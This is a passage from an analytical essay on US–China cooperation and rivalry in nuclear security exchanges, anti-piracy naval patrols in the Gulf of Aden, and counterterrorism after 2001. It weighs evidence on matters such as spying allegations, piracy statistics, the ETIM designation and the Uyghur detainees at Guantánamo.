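I find the panel's account the most convincing of these because the panel accepts that spying took place, which even Hecker does not deny, without claiming to know how much it mattered. Nobody has publicly shown that secrets left through the exchanges, but given the panel's uncertainty, it remains possible.

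### Learning how instead of what

Hecker argues that China's weapons programme was mainly a domestic achievement, helped by both legal and illegal borrowing, and that the Chinese were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in the design of any particular weapon. The weapons academy later rebuilt itself along American lines, with large experimental facilities and its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students by the end of 2021.

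This is a good answer to the claim that China simply copied stolen blueprints, but it also gives sceptics of cooperation a better argument than the Cox committee did. If knowing how to run a first-rate weapons laboratory is more useful than any blueprint, China may have gained more from open visits and university places than from spies. In Grieco's terms, both countries benefited from protection against nuclear theft, but the know-how was an extra gain for the rival's armed forces.

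The Americans also gained militarily from their visits, since they learned about China's test tunnels. The formal exchanges of the 1990s covered nuclear security and arms control, so much of the know-how must have reached China by other routes, such as students returning from American universities.

China's nuclear weapons program kept advancing after the exchanges ended. The country now has perhaps 600 warheads, and its academy continued to work with Russian weapons institutes. Hecker says, based on Russian open sources, that this work has dealt mostly with weapons science and very little with security or safeguards.

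### Two conditions

Both sides ended the laboratory exchanges. American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged contact after the Cox Report, and the Chinese government cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

Late in 2003 Linton Brooks, who headed the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, wrote to propose a fresh start. General Qian Shaojun, who ran research and manufacturing for China's nuclear weapons, wanted a second letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get Bush administration officials to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". He tried several times in 2005 and 2006 before concluding that the Chinese would have to accept this.

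Hu Side, a former head of the academy, explained to Hecker why the general would not give way. The Chinese public knew little about its own weapons programme and largely believed American accusations of theft. Scientists who had been national heroes were mocked, and some felt that even relatives doubted them. Beijing tried to repair the damage with a well-publicised ceremony and medals.

The Chinese cared so much about two words in a letter because they were defending their reputations at home. Concern for relative gains doesn't explain their reaction, though it can explain why the Americans grew suspicious. Zhang (2016) confirms the two conditions and adds that Washington offered statements about the future, which did not satisfy Beijing.

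### Revival on the civilian side

The Energy Department and China's civilian nuclear agencies resumed cooperation after the attacks of September 2001. In January 2004 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham signed an agreement with China on countering nuclear terrorism. When Hecker first raised nuclear terrorism with his Chinese colleagues, they told him it was not a problem in their country. Several visits and workshops helped change their minds as the 2008 Beijing Olympics approached.

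Los Alamos led a second joint demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in May 2005. It went further than the first, according to Sandia scientist Arian Pregenzer's *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (2011). The partners examined how two of the institute's working facilities were protected and installed an outdoor field for testing sensors. Pregenzer also lists workshops on finding a site's weak points and dealing with theft by staff.

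Before the Olympics, the two countries secured radioactive sources near the venues. These could not make a nuclear explosion, but a terrorist could scatter them with ordinary explosives. Hecker counts improvements to 11 facilities at eight sites, and Pregenzer counts seven sites. Both describe completed work on buildings, the most concrete result of the period, though the evidence is only a count of upgrades.

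### The Center of Excellence

Presidents Hu Jintao and Barack Obama announced the nuclear security centre at the first Nuclear Security Summit, in Washington in April 2010. Their governments signed a memorandum on it during Hu's visit to Washington in January 2011, and also agreed to set up a second centre at Qinhuangdao, where customs officers would learn to detect radiation. Builders broke ground for the nuclear security centre on 29 October 2013, a year or more later than planned, and finished in December 2015. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and the China Atomic Energy Authority opened it on 18 March 2016, two weeks before the last summit.

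Toni Feder (2011) reported in *US—China nuclear cooperation*, for *Physics Today*, that the United States had agreed to provide security equipment and expertise. In November 2011, China created a body within its Atomic Energy Authority to build, manage and operate the centre. That body, now called the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, still runs it. Pregenzer describes a substantial investment by both countries, but neither she nor Feder gives a sum or says how the two governments split the cost.

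The plans that Pregenzer described included classrooms, analytical laboratories and areas for testing security technology. Staff were to teach and test five things:

- safeguards, which are the checks that confirm nuclear material has not been diverted to weapons
- the physical protection, control and accounting of material
- the detection of nuclear material
- the measurement of nuclear material
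- emergency response

The planners based the centre's test facilities largely on Sandia's, which gives Sandia the clearest part of any American laboratory in the design. Other laboratories had helped train the people behind the centre. By July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at Los Alamos, Brookhaven or both, and Hecker credits this group with founding China's system of nuclear safeguards. Their home institution, the China Institute of Atomic Energy, later became the centre's main technical arm.

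The Department of Energy's announcement of the opening, *U.S. Energy Secretary Moniz and Chinese Atomic Energy Authority Open New Nuclear* (2016), credits the partnership with more than 50 training courses and technical exchanges. The centre was to draw on these to write its own Chinese curriculum and to offer training to other countries in the region. Moniz, whose department had helped equip the centre, called it "world-class".

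### The military stock stays outside

China's armed forces hold most of the country's weapons-usable material and all of its nuclear weapons. Before the centre opened, Zhang warned in *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security* that civilian cooperation would help little unless the partners knew what problems existed on the military side. In 2016 Zhang reported that the defence laboratories and facilities had still not formally taken part.

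The center had some indirect links to the defence sector. Some people from defence facilities attended workshops, and Zhang notes that the China Atomic Energy Authority controls nuclear material in both the civilian and military sectors and could pass lessons from one to the other. He thought it reasonable to assume that it would, but that is an assumption, and nuclear security needs a strict standard. President Xi Jinping told the 2014 summit that a bucket holds only as much water as its shortest plank allows. By that standard, which matches Barrett's idea of the weakest link, training civilian staff is of limited use if a military store is badly guarded.

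Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) described Zhang's proposal to restart the laboratory exchanges, beginning with less sensitive topics. Neither government took it up. Contact with Chinese weapons scientists continued only unofficially, mainly through workshops that Stanford University ran in Beijing from 2014 until the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them. Analysts from the academy's theoretical institute attended and worked with Americans on nuclear terrorism scenarios. Hecker, who had moved to Stanford in 2005, helped run the workshops and thought they came close to what the laboratories had hoped to do.

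### How official cooperation lapsed

Pan dates the main American turn away from nuclear cooperation to 2018, when Washington heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China, citing stolen technology and the risk of military use. The restrictions ended a plan by TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, to build its first reactor in China. They targeted reactor technology, so they do not fully explain why joint work on guarding nuclear material also faded. But nuclear trade and security cooperation had always been connected. In the 1990s Washington used the prospect of nuclear trade to persuade China to adopt better export controls, and by 2018 it no longer offered that incentive.

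The clearest Chinese decisions came earlier, when China broke with the American laboratories after the Cox Report and General Qian set conditions for resuming cooperation. Hecker adds that Chinese specialists faced severe limits on foreign travel after 2013. Neither he nor Pan names a Chinese decision that ended official work at the center.

Members of Congress have since become suspicious of research partnerships again. In *Containment Breach*, the House Select Committee on China identified about 4,350 research papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that involved both Energy Department support and Chinese partners. About 2,200 involved China's defence research and industrial base, and the partners included the weapons academy. These figures measure the amount of published collaboration, not what China gained from it. Hecker finds the document alarmingly similar to the Cox Report.

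Unofficial contact continues at the centre. On 28 and 29 July 2026 the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, the Chinese state body that runs it, hosted a Track II dialogue there with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The group has met several times since 2018. Experts discussed the use of AI to manage data and detect intruders, the security of small modular reactors, and rules against attacks by states on peaceful nuclear facilities. NTI (2026) reports that they found opportunities for the two governments to cooperate, but that strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement. The Chinese hosts included a state body, but NTI is private and cannot make promises for the US government.

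### What the participants can and cannot tell

Only participants could report that Chinese officials asked for weapon locks, or that an agreement failed over the word "beneficial". Their accounts are most reliable when participants with different views agree. Prindle wrote before anyone had accused the programme of leaking secrets, and described close supervision by six American government bodies as part of its design. Hecker complains about the same supervision nearly thirty years later. Since Prindle approved of the controls and Hecker resented them, the controls were very likely real, which weakens the Cox committee's suggestion that the contacts were uncontrolled.

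The same witnesses are less reliable on whether the work was worthwhile. Hecker ran the laboratory at the center of the scandal, Prindle and Pregenzer worked for Sandia, and Michael May, who edited the Stanford rebuttal, had once directed Livermore. Most of the Chinese testimony in English consists of private remarks that Hecker remembers or recorded, so readers cannot check it. Hecker also claims more than his evidence supports. He writes that the Americans are unsure how much the defence sites adopted, because they lost direct contact after the Cox Report, but a few pages later he concludes that the cooperation "greatly enhanced" security at all Chinese nuclear sites.

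A course at the centre protects plutonium only if trainees learn something new and return to sites that hold dangerous material, managers pay for changes, and guards keep to them after the inspectors leave. The Energy Department's count of 50 exchanges covers only the training, and measures it only by attendance. Better evidence would include the results of mock attacks on sites before and after training, or records of how often inventories failed to match. Zhang was still urging China to adopt realistic mock attacks, publish more about its nuclear security and let foreign experts evaluate it regularly.

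Auditors could at least follow Nunn–Lugar money into Russian sites. The United States sent China no money during the exchanges of the 1990s, and the equipment supplied later went to a training centre, not to the sites that store nuclear material. Even a perfect audit of that equipment would therefore not show the condition of those sites.

Hecker gives the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. He found almost no security at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in 1994 and reports a dramatic improvement over some 40 later visits. He is only one observer, and he saw mainly civilian sites. Over the same period, China also grew much richer, built a modern nuclear regulator and worked closely with the International Atomic Energy Agency. American help probably made the improvement come sooner, but we can't tell from Hecker's visits how much sooner.

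## Naval patrols against Somali piracy: incident counts and ship movements

On 26 December 2008, two Chinese destroyers and a supply ship sailed for the Gulf of Aden, between Somalia and Yemen on the route to the Suez Canal. General Qian still had no letter from Washington that satisfied him. American, European and Russian warships were already in the gulf. Somali pirates attacked 111 ships that year, almost three times as many as in 2007, according to *IMB reports unprecedented rise in maritime hijackings* (ICC, 2009). The International Maritime Bureau (IMB), part of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), collects reports of attacks from ships' masters.

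### Permission to enter Somali waters

Any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, but pirates could escape into Somalia's territorial waters, where foreign navies had no right to follow them and Somalia had no working coastguard. In June 2008 the UN Security Council's Resolution 1816 let states cooperating with Somalia's transitional government enter those waters and use "all necessary means" against pirates. In December, Resolution 1851 extended the permission to action on land. China and Russia voted for both. China usually opposes intervention in other countries, but in this case Somalia's government had asked for help.

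Beijing still took nearly a year to decide to send ships, according to *No Substitute for Experience* (Erickson and Strange, 2013). Chinese shipowners could not afford private guards at international prices, and the detour around the Cape of Good Hope made deliveries late. Ma Xiaojun, a professor at the Communist Party's Central Party School, questioned the choice, asking why the navy did not first subdue the pirates in the South China Sea. Navy lawyers had to work out what a captain could do to a captured pirate and what he would be held responsible for if he failed to save a ship. China at first planned only one year of patrols (Erickson and Strange, 2015).

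### How the navies shared the water

The Western navies worked in three groups: Combined Maritime Forces, a coalition under an American admiral in Bahrain; the European Union's Operation Atalanta; and a NATO mission that ended in 2016. China, Russia and India kept their ships under national command. The Western groups set up a transit corridor through the Gulf of Aden, about 490 nautical miles long, with a lane in each direction and warships watching each section. The Chinese navy gathered merchant ships at a meeting point and escorted them through in convoy. A typical crossing went like this:

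1. The shipping company registered the voyage with the EU mission's shipping centre, and could ask one of the national navies for a place in a convoy.
2. The ship joined the convoy, or entered the corridor at a time that grouped it with ships of similar speed.
3. If a suspicious boat approached, the master called a British-run reporting office.
4. The alert went out on Mercury, a message system that the EU centre runs, and any warship nearby responded under its own government's orders.

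Mercury also gives the navies, including China's and Russia's, direct lines to each other, according to *Coordinating and Deconflicting Naval Operations in the Western Indian Ocean*, by the London defence think tank RUSI. Officers met in person at conferences in Bahrain called SHADE (Shared Awareness and Deconfliction, which means keeping forces out of each other's way). The conferences began in 2008, and Chinese, Russian and Indian officers attended with NATO and the EU in July 2009, according to MarineLink's *Bahrain Meeting on Counterpiracy* (2009). Attendance is voluntary, and SHADE has no power to give navies orders.

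In early 2012 China, India and Japan agreed through SHADE to coordinate their escorts, according to Combined Maritime Forces' *40th SHADE Conference Held in Bahrain* (2017). Each quarter one navy set its timetable and the others fitted theirs around it. If each navy ran a convoy every six days (an invented interval) and all three left on the same day, a ship that had just missed them would wait six days. With departures staggered evenly, it would wait two. China and Japan quarrelled bitterly over disputed islands later that year, but according to EU NAVFOR both were still sending officers to SHADE in November 2017.

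Working side by side required much less trust than a joint force would have. No government had to agree on common rules for opening fire or put a crew under a foreign officer. The navies exchanged facts that a merchant captain might also know, such as convoy times and the position of a suspicious boat. If China had withdrawn its navy without warning, the ships in its convoys would have had to use the corridor, which would have kept working.

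Convoys also gave countries less reason to leave the patrolling to others. In the earlier patrol example, each patrol cost 3 units and gave each country 2 units of safety. Suppose instead that the patrol mostly escorts the sender's own trade, so the sender gets 3.5 units and its rival 0.5. The sender then nets 0.5 even if its rival sends no patrol. The rival also gains 0.5, so the gap is zero and k has no effect. Real convoys helped other countries more than this, since China's escorted foreign ships too.

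The arrangement did little to bring pirates to trial. A Chinese officer quoted by Erickson and Strange said his navy mainly drove pirates away or disarmed them, because it was hard to collect evidence and prosecute them. A crew that lost its guns could buy more and try again. Western navies also released many suspects, though they sent others for trial in Kenya and the Seychelles.

### Yearly attacks and hijackings

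The table below counts successful and failed attacks that the International Maritime Bureau (IMB) attributes to Somali pirates. The regional figures come from ICC's *Pirate attacks off Somalia already surpass 2008 figures* (2009) and, for later years, the IMB's *Piracy and Armed Robbery Against Ships* (2014). VOA and RTÉ's *Record number of seafarers kidnapped in 2010* (2011) reported the IMB's hijacking figures for 2009 and 2010, and ICC's *Piracy falls in 2012* (2013) gives those for 2011 and 2012.

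| Year | Gulf of Aden | Other waters | All attacks | Hijackings | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 92 | 19 | 111 | 42 | 38% |
| 2009 | 117 | 101 | 218 | 47 | 22% |
| 2010 | 53 | 166 | 219 | 49 | 22% |
| 2011 | 37 | 200 | 237 | 28 | 12% |
| 2012 | 13 | 62 | 75 | 14 | 19% |
| 2013 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 2 | 13% |

Somali pirates made 11 attempts in 2014, all of which failed, according to ICC's *SE Asia tanker hijacks rose in 2014* (2015). Danish Shipping's *Increasing Piracy Activity off Somalia* (2026) continues the IMB series, with two incidents in 2016, eight in 2017, three in 2018, two in total over the five years to 2023, eight in 2024 and five in 2025.

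Somali piracy surged again in 2026, when pirates attacked 15 ships and hijacked eight between January and September (The Maritime Executive, *Maritime Piracy in 2026 Fell to 1992 Levels Despite Somalia-Yemen Surge*, 2026). In April, about 30 men with rifles and grenade launchers seized the tanker Honour 25 and its 17 crew (Blackburn, *Incidents of piracy off Somalia surged in 2026*, 2026). Five of the crew died before the ship was recovered in late September (PortNews, *Global piracy drops to lowest level since 1992 with 51 incidents*, 2026).

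More than half of the attacks in 2026 succeeded, a higher share than in any year in the table, though 15 attacks are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The counts are also incomplete, because many attacks on fishing boats and dhows go unreported, according to RUSI's *Somali Piracy in 2026 is Not Just a Resurgence* (2026).

### What ended the first wave

Attacks in the Gulf of Aden fell by 64 between 2009 and 2010, and attacks in other waters rose by 65. The navies had concentrated on the Gulf, so they seem to have pushed the pirates out into the Indian Ocean, which is far too large to patrol. *The Business of Piracy in Somalia* (2013), by Sarah Percy and Anja Shortland, likewise found that the pirates widened their range, and that the navies met their declared aims but did not deter the pirates through 2011.

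Hijackings fell a year before attacks did. In 2011 pirates attacked more ships than in any other year but captured only 28, down from 49 in 2010, so ships had become harder to take. Crews were sailing faster, stringing razor wire along the rails and preparing strongrooms to lock themselves in. More owners were also hiring armed guards. In 2012 Andrew Shapiro, a US State Department official, said that pirates had never captured a ship with armed guards aboard. That is the best evidence that any single measure worked, although owners who hired guards probably took the other precautions too.

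Attacks then fell by two-thirds in 2012. The ICC credited navies that year with pre-emptive strikes and action against mother ships, the larger vessels that carried pirates' small boats far out to sea. In May an EU helicopter fired on pirate boats on a Somali beach. By then about 20 countries were holding more than 1,000 suspected or convicted pirates. Puntland, the semi-autonomous region where many of the gangs were based, was building a coastal police force with money from the United Arab Emirates.

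These changes came within about two years of each other, so annual totals don't show how much each contributed. Observers also disagree about whether stability on land reduces piracy. The IMB counted a steadier Somali government among the causes of the decline, while Percy and Shortland argued that pirates benefit from some stability because they need to hold ships and hostages safely for months. In *Attending SHADE*, the maritime security scholar Christian Bueger names the coordination at SHADE as a key factor.

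The International Maritime Bureau (IMB) has repeatedly urged navies to keep patrolling. It may be right, but insurers and shipping companies help fund its reporting centre, and they benefit when taxpayers pay to protect ships.

Later years give a rough test of the patrols. NATO's mission ended in December 2016 and was not replaced. Attacks rose in 2017 but soon almost vanished. Piracy increased again in 2024, when navies were busy with attacks on shipping in the Red Sea, and in 2026, when they were busy with the war between Iran, the United States and Israel. Redeployment to the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz has stretched the patrols thin, according to the Institute for Security Studies (2026). Danish Shipping also lists drought, illegal fishing and economic hardship as possible causes. On this evidence, patrols help keep piracy down, but ending the first wave probably also required the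 guards and precautions on board ships.

China's share of the credit is even harder to measure. By 2015 its navy had escorted about 6,000 merchant ships in more than 800 convoys, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Global Maritime Presence*. Roughly 20,000 ships use the Gulf of Aden each year, so China escorted about one passage in twenty over that period. The escorts may also have deterred attacks on nearby ships, which convoy counts don't include.

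### The joint drills

American and Chinese crews first trained together against piracy in September 2012, when the destroyer *Winston S. Churchill* and the frigate *Yiyang* practised boarding and searching a ship in the Gulf of Aden. The helicopter landings followed in 2013, and the two navies held another drill in December 2014. These were short, rehearsed events, and the patrols did not depend on them.

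American law kept joint exercises between the American and Chinese navies modest. In October 1999, five months after the public release of the Cox Report, Congress barred the Pentagon from contacts that would inappropriately expose China's military to American skills in 12 areas. These areas include sending forces overseas and advanced logistics, which limited what an American destroyer could demonstrate far from home. They also include chemical and biological defence, so the law would constrain a joint military exercise against bioterrorism too.

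### The Djibouti objection

In August 2017 China opened its first overseas military base, in Djibouti, a few miles from the main American base in Africa. Sceptics see the piracy mission as preparation for the base. Erickson and Strange (2015), in *Six Years at Sea… and Counting*, had already reported that the patrols were prompting discussion in China of more permanent "access points" abroad. They also found that thousands of sailors had gained experience in distant waters, some of it useful closer to home, and that some officers were promoted quickly afterwards. China also sent submarines, which are of little use against pirates in small boats. Michael McDevitt, a retired American rear admiral, called the patrols a "battle-laboratory" in which China could watch the world's leading navies at work.

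Erickson and Strange describe piracy as a serious danger to Chinese trade and sailors, and sending warships as a "least-worst" response when the alternatives were poor. China acted under UN authority and provided a public good, after years of complaints that it did too little for international security. Its one-year plan does not suggest that a base was the goal from the start. But Erickson and Strange also write that senior leaders saw the deployment as a step in modernising the armed forces, so protecting trade and training the navy were both motives.

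The United States could not have prevented this by refusing to cooperate, because the high seas are open to every navy and China could have run its convoys without attending SHADE or drilling with Americans. In Grieco's formula, W should therefore include only what China gained because the United States worked with it, which was some familiarity with Western procedures and perhaps a better reputation. American officers learned about Chinese ships in return. The training that worries the US Navy came mostly from the voyages, and China needed Djibouti's consent for the base rather than American consent.

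### Why the Red Sea was different

In November 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea, next to the waters where the navies had worked together for 15 years. They seized one ship and fired missiles and drones at many others, saying they were acting against Israel's war in Gaza. China trades heavily with Europe through the Red Sea and already had warships in the region, but it did not join the defensive operation that the United States announced in December. American officials asked Beijing to press Iran instead. China and Russia abstained in January 2024 when the Security Council condemned the attacks.

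Somali pirates threatened any ship worth a ransom, but the Houthis chose their targets by nationality and politics. They reportedly assured China and Russia that their ships could pass safely. A missile still hit a Chinese-owned tanker in March 2024, but Chinese shipping was in less danger than American or British shipping. China and the United States no longer faced an equal threat, and Grieco's theory predicts that the less exposed rival will hold back from cooperating.

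The Houthis also had the backing of Iran, which armed them and sold most of its oil to China, whereas no government defended the Somali pirates. After American and British forces began bombing Yemen in January 2024, joining the Americans would have meant taking sides in a Middle Eastern war.

International law was also less helpful against the Houthis, because it defines piracy as violence for private ends and theirs were political. Years earlier, the Chinese navy lawyer Xing Guangmei had pointed to this gap, warning that if pirates and terrorists joined forces, navies would need a new Security Council resolution to act against them. The Council's January 2024 resolution noted states' right to defend their ships but gave them no authority like the one it had granted in 2008.

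Officers still met through SHADE, whose December 2024 conference concentrated on the Red Sea crisis, according to EU NAVFOR's *52nd SHADE Conference in Bahrain* (2024). But the methods that had worked against small boats suited missiles badly. A helicopter can reach a ship in time if the crew holds off pirates for half an hour, but a missile arrives within minutes. To defend each other's convoys against missiles, navies need to exchange radar data almost instantly, which they normally do only with allies.

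## US–China counterterrorism after 2001: a cooperation that broke down

Governments have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, as they have for piracy. The United States and China nevertheless promised to fight it together after the attacks of 11 September 2001. China had its own reasons, since it blamed Muslim separatists for bombings in Xinjiang in the 1990s. Xinjiang, in the north-west, is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, and many of them call the region East Turkestan.

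The fullest account of the first nine years is Kan's *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (2010), a report for the US Congress. It draws mostly on official statements, press reports and court rulings, which are better evidence of when officials met than of what they told each other.

### Talks, an FBI office and port inspections

Relations between the United States and China had been poor since April 2001, when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided. On the night of the 11 September attacks, George W. Bush told his advisers that they now had a "great opportunity" to engage Russia and China. The next day President Jiang Zemin telephoned Bush to promise help, and China voted for a Security Council resolution against terrorism.

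Counterterrorism officials met in Washington in September 2001 and in Beijing in December. Francis Taylor, who led the American side, then announced that the two governments would consult twice a year and set up a working group on terrorist finance. China also agreed to consider an old American request for an FBI office at the US embassy in Beijing. It approved the office in February 2002, the finance group met at the US Treasury in May, and the FBI's representative arrived in September.

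The Chinese army never joined the American-led coalition, and Kan found no counterterrorism operations in which it worked with American forces. Jones's report of joint intelligence operations against Uyghurs in Afghanistan is consistent with this, since intelligence agencies could have run those without the army. In December 2002 James Kelly, a senior State Department official, defended the policy by saying that Washington was sharing counterterrorism information with Beijing "to an unprecedented extent". An FBI assistant director who visited Beijing in 2007 was still asking for more information.

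Cooperation on port security had more visible results. In 2003 China joined an American program to inspect cargo containers before they sailed for the United States, and American customs officers began work in Shanghai in 2005. Later that year the two governments agreed to install radiation detectors at Chinese ports.

Bush told Congress in January 2002 that a common danger was "erasing old rivalries". A week later his CIA director, George Tenet, testified that the September 11 attacks had not changed the fundamentals of China's approach to the United States.

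### The evidence against ETIM

In December 2001 Taylor said American forces had captured people from western China who were fighting alongside al-Qaeda. But he declined to call the "East Turkestan" movement terrorist, and he urged Beijing to treat Uyghur grievances as a political matter. The next month China's government published a report that blamed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) and other groups for attacks in the 1990s and linked them to Osama bin Laden.

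Washington changed its position on 26 August 2002, when Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage announced in Beijing that the United States had designated ETIM a terrorist group, which froze any assets it held under American control. The UN added ETIM to its al-Qaeda sanctions list on 11 September 2002, according to the United Nations' *Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement*. According to UN News' *Security Council adds 2 names to list of Al-Qaida and Taliban operatives*, China submitted the name, but Kan writes that the United States, Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan made the request too. In 2004 the State Department also put ETIM on its Terrorist Exclusion List, which keeps a group's members and supporters out of the country.

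American officials said ETIM had links to al-Qaeda and had attacked civilians. The US embassy in Beijing suggested the group had planned to attack the American embassy in Kyrgyzstan, and the Kyrgyz foreign minister mentioned a Uyghur found with a map of embassies. The best evidence came two years later from ETIM's deputy leader, Abudula Kariaji, who said the group had met bin Laden in 1999 and had sent militants trained in explosives into China. He said bin Laden let some Uyghurs train in Afghanistan but would not support their fight against Chinese rule.

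The evidence for China's list of attacks was much weaker:

- No group calling itself ETIM had claimed any of the attacks of the 1990s. The earliest mention of the name that Kan found was in a Russian newspaper in 2000, and Chinese officials did not use it publicly until after September 2001.
- The Chinese report described bombings in early 1998 that injured 11 people. Neither Chinese nor foreign media had reported them at the time, and Xinjiang's leaders had said that the region had no major violent incidents that year.
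- In April 1998 an official Chinese journal had stated that the country had no terrorist organisations.
- ETIM's leader, Hasan Mahsum, denied any organisational link with al-Qaeda or the Taliban, though he admitted that some Uyghurs had joined the Taliban.

A small armed group with some connection to al-Qaeda very probably existed, but the public record doesn't show that it carried out the attacks China attributed to it. Kelly denied that the listing was a concession to Beijing, but on the same visit Armitage had thanked China for its support at the Security Council. American officials may have listed the group both because they considered it a threat and as a concession to Beijing.

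Violence in Xinjiang did increase later. UCDP's *China*, an entry in a Swedish database of armed conflicts, lists 2008 as the first year in which fighting involving ETIM killed at least 25 people. In that year's deadliest attack, two men drove a truck into border police in Kashgar and threw bombs, killing 16. American analysts counted it as terrorism, but even Xinjiang's police chief said he had no proof of ETIM's involvement.

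### The Uyghurs at Guantánamo

The United States held 22 Uyghurs at Guantánamo Bay, its naval base in Cuba. Most had fled from Afghanistan to Pakistan after the American bombing began. Pakistanis there welcomed them, lured them into a mosque and handed them to the American military.

In September 2002, a month after the ETIM announcement, American officials let a Chinese delegation into Guantánamo to question Uighur detainees. Amnesty International disclosed the visit in 2004, and the US Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, confirmed it in 2008. According to ABC News' *U.S. Soldiers Did 'Dirty Work' for Chinese Interrogators*, an FBI agent told Fine's office that one detainee complained of being woken every 15 minutes the night before his interrogation. HuffPost's *Uighurs* quotes a second agent's report of sleep deprivation, which does not make clear whether the Chinese carried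 it out themselves. Both agents were repeating what others had told them, but Fine testified to Congress that American interrogators had collaborated with the Chinese.

The detainees also said the Americans gave the delegation personal files on them and their families. If that is true, the United States identified the men's relatives to the government they had fled.

Washington had little need of its own to question the Uyghur prisoners, so it could offer China access to them as a favour without giving up much. An American document in Unredacted's *Declassified documents describe China Taliban relations and fears about Uighur guerillas* (2023) describes Uyghur militants as capable fighters who did not threaten American interests in the region.

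By late 2003 the Pentagon had reportedly decided it could release 15 of the 22. It thought five had simply been in the wrong place, and ten posed little risk because their enemy was the Chinese government. Beijing wanted all 22 back, but Secretary of State Colin Powell ruled this out in 2004 because American policy forbade sending prisoners to a country where they were likely to face torture.

The United States asked more than 100 countries to take the Uyghurs it held at Guantánamo Bay. Albania accepted five in 2006 and refused a Chinese demand to extradite them. In 2008 a US appeals court reviewed the evidence against another of the detainees, Huzaifa Parhat, and found that the military had relied on classified documents that did not identify their sources. Parhat argued that several key statements in them had come from the Chinese government. If he was right, Chinese accusations had appeared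 in American files as if they were American intelligence.

A federal judge ordered the remaining 17 released into the United States that October, but the appeals court reversed him, and Congress barred spending on any such release. Defense Secretary Robert Gates conceded that it was hard to persuade other countries to accept men the United States would not take itself. Bermuda, Palau, Switzerland and El Salvador took 14 of them. The last three went to Slovakia at the end of 2013, more than a decade after their capture.

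### The later talks

Contact continued during the Guantánamo dispute. Before the 2008 Olympics, China turned down the Pentagon's offer of security help but accepted radiation specialists from the US Energy Department. In 2009 a Chinese military intelligence chief visited his American counterpart in Washington. He complained about leaks to the press that a Chinese submarine had closely followed an American aircraft carrier in 2006, and raised the alleged terrorist ties of Uyghurs.

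That December, Cambodia sent 20 Uyghur asylum seekers back to China despite American protests, and Washington responded by suspending a shipment of 200 military trucks and trailers to Cambodia. The United States was by then sharing intelligence about terrorism with China while punishing another country for handing over people China linked to terrorism.

Attacks on civilians in China made the talks more urgent. In March 2014, knife attackers killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, far from Xinjiang. That May, bombers killed 39 at a market in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. American and Chinese officials held counterterrorism consultations in Washington that July and in Beijing in August 2015.

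In ChinaFile's *Should the U.S. Cooperate with China on Terrorism?* (2014), the journalist Richard Bernstein wrote that the two countries should of course cooperate, but he doubted that they could. He said China had treated almost any dissent in Xinjiang as international terrorism since 2001. After terrorists attacked Paris in November 2015, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fighting the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) should be an important part of the international counterterrorism effort. ChinaFile's *Is China a Credible Partner in Fighting Terror?* (2015) noted that a Chinese operation that same week had killed 17 alleged terrorists, including women and children.

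### How China defines the enemy

Under their own definitions, both governments treat a Uyghur who bombs a market as an enemy, but only China treats one who peacefully asks for independence the same way. The American order used against ETIM covers violent or dangerous acts that appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government. China also counts political violence as terrorism, but it groups terrorism with separatism and extremism as "three evil forces". It signed a treaty against all three with Russia and four Central Asian states in June 2001, three months before the attacks in the United States.

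China applied its definition of terrorism widely. Its first list of "East Turkestan terrorist organisations", issued in 2003, included the World Uyghur Youth Congress, an exile group that later merged into the main Uyghur advocacy organisation. Mahsum, who topped the accompanying list of wanted terrorists, was already dead. Beijing could also avoid calling an attack terrorism. When bombs on two buses killed two people in Kunming in July 2008, a video claimed responsibility in the name of the Turkistan Islamic Party, which is apparently ETIM under another name. Officials denied the claim and called the bombing sabotage. The Olympics were less than three weeks away, and China had little wish to publicise a terrorist threat.

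In May 2014 Beijing launched a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" in Xinjiang. Regional rules that took effect in April 2017 listed 15 signs of extremism, including "abnormal" beards, face veils and refusing to watch state television. That year the authorities began detaining people in large numbers without trial. Outside researchers most often estimate that about a million people were detained, mostly Uyghurs, but China has never published figures to check this against. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

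China calls the camps vocational training centres and announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. It credits its measures with ending terrorist attacks in Xinjiang after 2016. A government white paper of March 2019 reported that the authorities had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014 and punished more than 30,000 people for illegal religious activities. Terrorist attacks had killed Chinese civilians, and a campaign on that scale may have prevented more attacks, but the white paper lists the punishment of religious offences among its counterterrorism results.

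### Sanctions and the delisting

In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations over abuses in Xinjiang. They included police agencies and AI companies that made surveillance technology, such as SenseTime and Megvii. In July 2020 the United States sanctioned Chen Quanguo, the region's Communist Party leader, and in January 2021 it declared that China was committing genocide.

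Secretary of State Mike Pompeo removed ETIM from the Terrorist Exclusion List in an order dated 20 October 2020. The State Department said it had seen no credible evidence for more than a decade that ETIM still existed, according to Dawn's *US removes shadowy group condemned by China from terror list* (2020). Yet in February 2018, American commanders in Afghanistan had announced that they had bombed training sites used by ETIM. Differences in naming may explain part of the contradiction, since many of the group's fighters called themselves the Turkistan Islamic Party.

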